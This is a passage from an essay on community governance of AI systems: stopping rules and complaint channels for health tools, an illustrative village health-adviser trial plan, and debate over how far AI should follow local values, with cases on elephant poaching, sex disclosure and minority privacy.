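### Complaints and the power to stop

Any member of Penda's staff can report a safety concern. The first study produced 12 reports, seven from the group with the tool and five from the group without it. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Reporting depends on someone noticing a problem and speaking up, so it can miss patients who go elsewhere.

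The reports included two deaths, one in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the hidden software had produced several red alerts. Reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen and followed them. In the group with the tool, an infant died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

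The first case shows an ethical problem with shadow mode. It gives evaluators a fair comparison, but they can see a warning that the clinician never receives. A senior clinician could read hidden red alerts about life-threatening conditions as they arrive and intervene if necessary. This would make the comparison less clean, but that seems a minor drawback.

Penda's leaders and quality team ran the rollout, with approval from Kenyan health authorities and an ethics committee. Van Lier and colleagues propose treating the introduction of an autonomous system as a social experiment that proceeds in small steps and can be changed or stopped at each one. They leave open who should have the authority to stop it. Bondi and colleagues' framework gives that authority to community representatives as well as designers.

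Residents may also be able to negotiate such a right. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a comment mainly about data centres and the most advanced AI, recommends enforceable agreements between companies and communities when residents have enough bargaining power to get them. For a village service, a short written agreement could state who may pause the system and on what grounds.

### An example plan for a village health adviser

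The service, villages and figures in the following plan are invented for illustration. Residents phone an AI adviser, describe a health problem, and hear what to do and whether to see a nurse.

| Part of the plan | Details |
|---|---|
| Community | Residents of 34 villages in one district, who speak two local languages |
| Claimed benefit | More children with danger signs, such as convulsions, reach a clinic within a day (50% now, 65% hoped for) |
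| Likely mismatches | The adviser misses a local word for convulsions, sends people to a closed clinic, recommends a medicine that no local shop sells, or reads out private advice on a shared phone |
| Before launch | Residents record 300 descriptions of danger signs in their own words, and the adviser must refer every one. For four weeks it drafts answers that only nurses see |
| Trial | A public lottery gives 17 villages the adviser for six months. The other 17 keep their present service |
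| Main measure | Health workers visit households in all 34 villages each month and record how soon children with danger signs reached a clinic |
| Other measures | Nurses check 100 random answers a week. Interviewers talk to people who stopped calling. The project records nurses' extra hours and compares results by language |
| Complaints | Residents can complain by phone, to a health worker or at a village meeting. Someone outside the project keeps the record |

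The stopping rules also say who makes each decision.

| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Pause everywhere the same day | Any nurse on the project |
| Nurses find five or more unsafe answers in a week's 100 | Pause everywhere until a repair passes the original test | The lead nurse |
| One language has twice the other's error rate for a month | Send calls in that language to nurses | The lead nurse |
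| A village meeting votes to leave | End the service in that village | The village |
| The trial shows no clear gain after six months | Do not expand the service | A committee of residents and district health staff |

The developer may repair the adviser but may not restart it without the agreement of the lead nurse and the committee.

The test before launch uses 300 descriptions because zero misses would then suggest a true miss rate below about 1% (3 ÷ 300). With 100 descriptions, the limit would be about 3%.

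The number of villages depends on the main measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, a simple trial needs about 170 children in each group. Children in the same village tend to have similar results, so the planners must multiply this number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of children per village and ρ is how similar their results are. With 20 children per village and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 325 children, or 17 villages. If the planners instead wanted to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5%, they would need about 10,800 patients in each group even before this adjustment. The smaller trial has its own limit, since it would probably miss a gain of only 5 percentage points.

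The rule about unsafe answers can pause a good adviser needlessly or be too slow to pause a bad one. If 1% of the adviser's answers are unsafe, the rule has about a 9% chance of causing a needless pause during the six months. If 5% are unsafe, it has about a 92% chance of triggering a pause within three weeks. Pausing at three unsafe answers instead of five would catch the bad adviser sooner, usually in the first week, but it would also stop the good one about once every three months. Residents should help choose the threshold because the choice can't be made on statistics alone. A village several hours from the nearest nurse, for example, might accept more bad advice to avoid weeks without any advice.

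## How far a system should follow local values

A village that accepts more bad advice to avoid going weeks without advice is mostly risking its own health, which is a good reason to let it choose. But suppose the same village votes to have the adviser report women's medical questions to their husbands. The developers could do as the village asks, refuse, or first ask the women in private. Researchers disagree about how much authority a community should have over a system's aims, and about who may limit that authority.

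### Shared limits with room for local variation

People disagree about morality for good reasons, so even a developer who found the correct moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone of it. Building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who reject it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could each accept for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called such an agreement an overlapping consensus.

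One place to look is the society that will use the system. Critics of American software that makes parole recommendations, for instance, judged it by the standards of fairness in the country's own justice system. Gabriel gives three reasons why local principles may not be enough:

- Some societies support oppressive practices, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to use AI there however they like.
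- Decent people with different moral views still come into conflict, so systems that each follow local principles could recreate those conflicts.
- Advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, just as the internet's basic design still matters everywhere despite efforts to localise it.

The wider agreement could be human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought and a basis in international law. On this view, a system could follow local values as long as it respected those rights.

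The more a limit demands, the fewer people agree to it. A duty not to harm people has wide support but leaves many choices open, while a duty to provide health care or education would give developers more guidance but has less support worldwide. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe individuals, so it is unclear how they apply to a chatbot. Gabriel takes a partial answer from the philosopher Henry Shue, which is that rights protect people against common threats, and new technology can create new threats. An AI adviser that passes on private medical questions could be such a threat.

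Experts and companies may also end up writing the "shared" principles for everyone else. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But companies produced the largest share of the documents, regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in them, and their definitions of the principles differed. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that such principles are legitimate only if people have a recognised right to influence them. Human rights have a better claim to global support than these documents, but a village could still ask for a say in how a developer interprets them.

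### Communities that set their own aims

Whoever runs a model's final training has a lot of control over which views it repeats to millions of people. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that a few companies hold this power because they decide what counts as helpful or harmful. Recruiting more diverse judges does not take that power away from the companies. For example, Peter and Devlin say that after the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its next models.

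Their remedy is to move control to the people concerned, and they use two fictional examples to show that the right arrangement depends on how the system is used.

| | Chatbot that informs voters | Game characters based on real communities |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | Democratic institutions or a trusted third party, with political parties, citizens and independent monitors | Each community, for its own portrayal |
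| What the model should say | A range of reasonable political views, from agreed sources | Whatever suits the particular character |
| Training | RLHF, because its tendency towards uniform answers is useful here | A separate adapter for each community, which licenses it to the game studio |
| If people disagree | They seek a consensus, and a central authority may decide if they fail | A subgroup can train its own adapter |

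Peter and Devlin would not let each political party run its own chatbot, because voters might then hear only from their own side. Decentralisation here means moving power from foreign companies to national institutions, which may still seem remote to a village. The communities in the game get far more control, because one that dislikes a storyline could withdraw its licence.

*AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, argues from Taiwan's experience with scam advertisements. In 2024, scammers were flooding Taiwan with AI-generated advertisements, including one in which a fake Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave investment advice. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen citizens to ask what to do. It then convened 447 people who resembled the population in age, education, region and occupation to deliberate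 in groups of ten. Parliament unanimously supported new laws within months, and Tang says the scam advertisements were gone by 2025.

Tang also proposes "community-scale assistants" that developers would adapt to a community's history, dialect and norms. Their training would reward answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. The Taiwanese case is good evidence that ordinary citizens can help make policy on AI, but weaker evidence for these assistants. The citizens' proposals led to national laws that applied to everyone, and Tang, who took part in the work, does not compare Taiwan with a country that used another method.

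The main objection to local control is relativism. If a community's values determine what a system should do, nobody outside has grounds to object when those values are cruel. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that people could use cultural values to justify oppression, and suggest that game studios may need to moderate what the communities' models produce. This is sensible, but it gives the studio back some of the power the proposal was meant to remove. In practice, local control also needs outside limits, so the disagreement with Gabriel is mostly about who sets those limits and how much they cover.

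### The community as a middle course

Lin and Wei, who developed CommunityBench, defend community-level alignment as a compromise between a single standard for everyone and a separate model for each person. A single standard can push aside minority norms, while separate models would be expensive and have little data to learn from. Members of a community share many values, so their combined judgements give a clearer signal than one person's.

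There are also moral reasons to prefer a community's values to an individual's. A person may want help to hurt someone, and Gabriel notes that aligning AI with the community's moral beliefs would often prevent it from helping. Communities also have to make some decisions together, such as where to dig a village well, even if each person has an adviser that suits them.

This position is weak because it assumes that members agree. In Lin and Wei's data, communities were often divided over which comment was best, and models had trouble predicting minority views. A community model can therefore fail to reflect the values of a minority within a village, just as a general model fails to reflect those of the village as a whole. Developers can reduce the problem by recording how members disagreed, but a model that has to give one answer will still disappoint some of them.

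### Who holds power and who answers for harm

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. It finds that 79% did not define or describe values, 91% did not say which group's values they meant, and 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for their values. It also says that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company claimed that its method aligned them with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

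The figures are less precise than they look, because the two researchers who read each paper agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values and 80% on whether it named a group. The sample also started with four well-known papers on training models from human feedback and added papers that cited them, so a focus on preferences is unsurprising. Even so, the omissions seem too common for the basic finding to be wrong.

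Smart and colleagues make a stronger claim in passing, citing Gebru and Torres. They say that treating misaligned AI as a danger to be controlled helps developers and deployers evade accountability. Their review does not test this, but the health-cost algorithm may be the kind of case they have in mind. The algorithm was misaligned with patients' needs, but saying only that leaves out that its designers chose cost as the target and that health systems bought it.

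A defender of the term can reply that a developer can still say whose values a system follows, who chose them and who will answer for mistakes. Accountability also doesn't determine what the system should do. A village council could take full responsibility for reporting women's questions to their husbands, and the women would be no better off, except that having a named person responsible would tell them where to complain.

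A project could combine all of these positions, for instance by letting a community decide within the limits of human rights and making one official accountable for the result. Some cases are harder because the positions conflict or provide no guidance.

### A community that hunts elephants

Bondi and colleagues imagine a community that finds elephant hunting acceptable and an AI system whose designers want to prevent poaching. Intel's TrailGuard AI, an existing anti-poaching system, searches for poachers in photographs from hidden cameras, which could identify individual people.

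Human rights offer little guidance on hunting elephants, because they protect people. They might even favour the hunters, if the hunters depend on the meat for food. Gabriel thinks AI should be able to take account of animals and the natural world, but he does not claim that people everywhere agree about hunting.

Local control gives a clearer answer if the community will use the system itself, since people are unlikely to want a tool that works against them. But a camera network would monitor the hunters on someone else's behalf. Elephants also move between villages, and a neighbouring village may earn money from tourists who come to see them, so it is hard to say that the decision belongs to the hunters alone. Whoever decides, residents would need to know who will be accountable if the software misidentifies a herder as a poacher.

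Bondi and colleagues advise designers to consult the community before investing much, and to end the project if they cannot reconcile the difference. Ending an AI project would not give hunters a veto over the elephants' survival, because the hunting ban would remain and conservationists could still argue for better enforcement or pay farmers for crops that elephants destroy. Residents can contest those measures more openly than they can contest a hidden camera. The case for ending the project is less convincing when a species is close to extinction, because a delay could do permanent damage. A government might then be justified in using the cameras against local wishes, but it should not describe them as a community project.

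### A family that wants to know its baby's sex

ASHABot rejects questions about an unborn baby's sex because India bans disclosure to prevent families from aborting girls. A family may still want to know, and its neighbours may think the request normal.

Here a local wish conflicts with a national law, and the law is consistent with the human right to equal treatment. Gabriel's position therefore supports the refusal. He warns that a system that simply satisfies people's preferences can act on entrenched discrimination, and a preference for sons is a good example. Peter and Devlin's position probably supports the refusal too, because ASHABot is more like their chatbot for voters, which needs common rules, than like a game character.

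The harm that the law tries to prevent justifies ASHABot's rule. The law alone would not be a sufficient reason. If a government legally ordered the bot to report every woman who asked about contraception, the developers would still have good grounds to refuse.

The bot cannot distinguish families who are only curious from those who might act on the answer, and nobody can take back an answer that leads to an abortion. The family also loses little, since a chatbot cannot determine the baby's sex without a scan. These reasons support refusing even if most families who ask are only curious and the refusal treats them as suspects.

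A filter that refuses too much could be more harmful. Health workers also use ASHABot to ask about the LADO scheme, which pays families with a baby girl. A filter that reacted to any mention of a girl could keep a poor family from learning about the money, which would work against the purpose of the law. The developers should test the filter on legitimate questions as well as forbidden ones, and tell health workers why the bot refuses.

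### A minority that its leaders do not speak for

The village that wants to inform husbands has voted, and perhaps its leaders sincerely believe they speak for everyone. But the women may have stayed silent at the meeting or stayed at home. The size of the majority doesn't settle the matter, because the harm would fall on a few people, as in Bondi and colleagues' case of a polluting factory near a river.

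Gabriel discusses a thought experiment by Rawls in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in society. Someone who might turn out to be a wife in this village would have a strong reason to reject the rule about husbands. But the developers would have to imagine her position, and they could get it wrong. Some women may want their husbands to hear the advice, perhaps because their husbands pay for the journey to the clinic. It would be better to keep questions private by default and let each woman decide whom to tell.

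Asking members of a minority what they need does not always reveal it. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little, and Gabriel uses this to argue against relying on preferences. A woman who has never had private medical advice may say that she does not need it. This argument is risky, since an outsider can use it to dismiss anything she says. It seems reasonable to use it only to justify offering an option, and never to force that option on someone who has turned it down.

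Peter and Devlin propose letting the minority leave. If some bankers dislike how the larger group portrays bankers, they can form "bankers for Bitcoin" and train their own version. This works for game characters because one group's portrayal does not prevent another's, but it does not work for people who live beside the factory, because they all share the same river. A group that cannot leave needs a protected say in the common decision.

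### Who counts as the community

In these cases, the relevant community depends on the decision. The caller alone can decide whether the adviser speaks slowly, but a rule about disclosing a baby's sex affects the whole country, and elephant conservation affects several villages and people far away. It is therefore more useful to ask who each decision will affect than to treat the village as the relevant community for every decision.

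Someone still has to decide who is affected before those people have been consulted. Bondi and colleagues leave the first list of affected groups to the designers and their partners, who should add any group they later find they missed. Publishing the list would give anyone left out a chance to object. Effects can also spread so far that almost anyone could claim a say, so organisers will have to give more weight to those who stand to lose the most.

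People also belong to several communities at once. A farmer may be a woman, a Bhojpuri speaker and a member of a low caste. Lin and Wei suggest modelling individuals as combinations of their communities, and report that a small model trained on community preferences predicted people's survey answers better than prompting did. This result does not show which of the farmer's communities should decide what advice she gets.

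### When values change

Peter and Devlin describe cultures as the product of continuing debate among their members. A system that presents one answer as "the local view" therefore favors one side of that debate, and it may keep doing so after the community has moved to the other. If a village's young people no longer accept a custom, an AI adviser trained on old records could overstate how widely the custom is accepted.

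The usual remedy is regular review. Gabriel thinks people should still endorse a principle after seeing it in practice, and a developer can find out whether they do only by asking them again. But if a simple vote can change any rule at any time, a temporary majority could remove a protection that a minority depends on. Developers can deal with this by making some rules harder to change. A village meeting might be able to change the adviser's tone or examples each season, but changing the privacy rule would also require the agreement of the women it protects.

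### Stereotypes and local elites

Tailoring can reduce people to a caricature of their group. Peter and Devlin give the example of older people with little money, who may be wary of authority in a way that neither older people nor poorer people are in general. A developer might try to reproduce their views by combining an "elderly" adapter with a "working class" one, and then see no need to ask them. Peter and Devlin say the people themselves must be involved, if they want to be represented at all.

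A general model has stereotypes too, so removing all local adaptation would not solve the problem. Developers can treat local information as a starting point that each user can correct, and they can avoid guessing a person's group from her name or dialect. For a farmer, it is usually enough to know her crop, her soil and whether she uses chemicals.

Local control can also strengthen people who already have power. The Indonesian villages showed little sign of this when they chose aid recipients, but a system that gives advice every day gives leaders more opportunities to exploit it than a single payment does. Developers may not notice this, since none of the eight projects that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied had checked for caste bias.

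Supporters of local control can reply that central control also gives power to an elite, a few company employees whom villagers cannot vote out or even meet. They can also choose participants by lottery, as Taiwan did, so that local leaders do not pick them. A lottery can still miss small groups, and a powerful landowner can still intimidate participants. An office outside the village that accepts anonymous complaints would help with intimidation if users trusted it.

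### What separate systems cost small groups

Many of the costs of a separate system do not depend on how many people use it. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year to collect local data and to adapt and test a model. That is 10 cents per person for a language with 500,000 users, but $10 per person for one with 5,000, which may be more than a health service can spend on advice.

Skilled staff are also scarce. An African developer told Varuvel Dennison and colleagues that many non-profits could not match the salaries or working conditions of large technology firms. Indian organisations built ReadAI and LegalTranslateAI, and using these tools in Colombia and Bangladesh has mostly meant adapting them. Peter and Devlin accept that many communities lack the money, time or expertise to train even a small adapter, and suggest that universities or public funds could supply the tools.

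A small group's own system could be much worse than the general one. If a safety problem appeared, a large company might repair its model within days, while the group's only engineer might have left. The usual alternative is to share a system with larger groups, which is cheaper but gives the small group less say in how it works.

These options can be combined. Several small groups could share a model, a test team and an emergency line, but keep separate instructions and documents. Each group could have a guaranteed seat in decisions about the shared parts and the right to block changes that would harm it in particular. Without that right, a small group that cannot afford its own system would have to use one it cannot influence. Larger groups might complain that this gives a few thousand people too much influence, but the right would cover only a few decisions.
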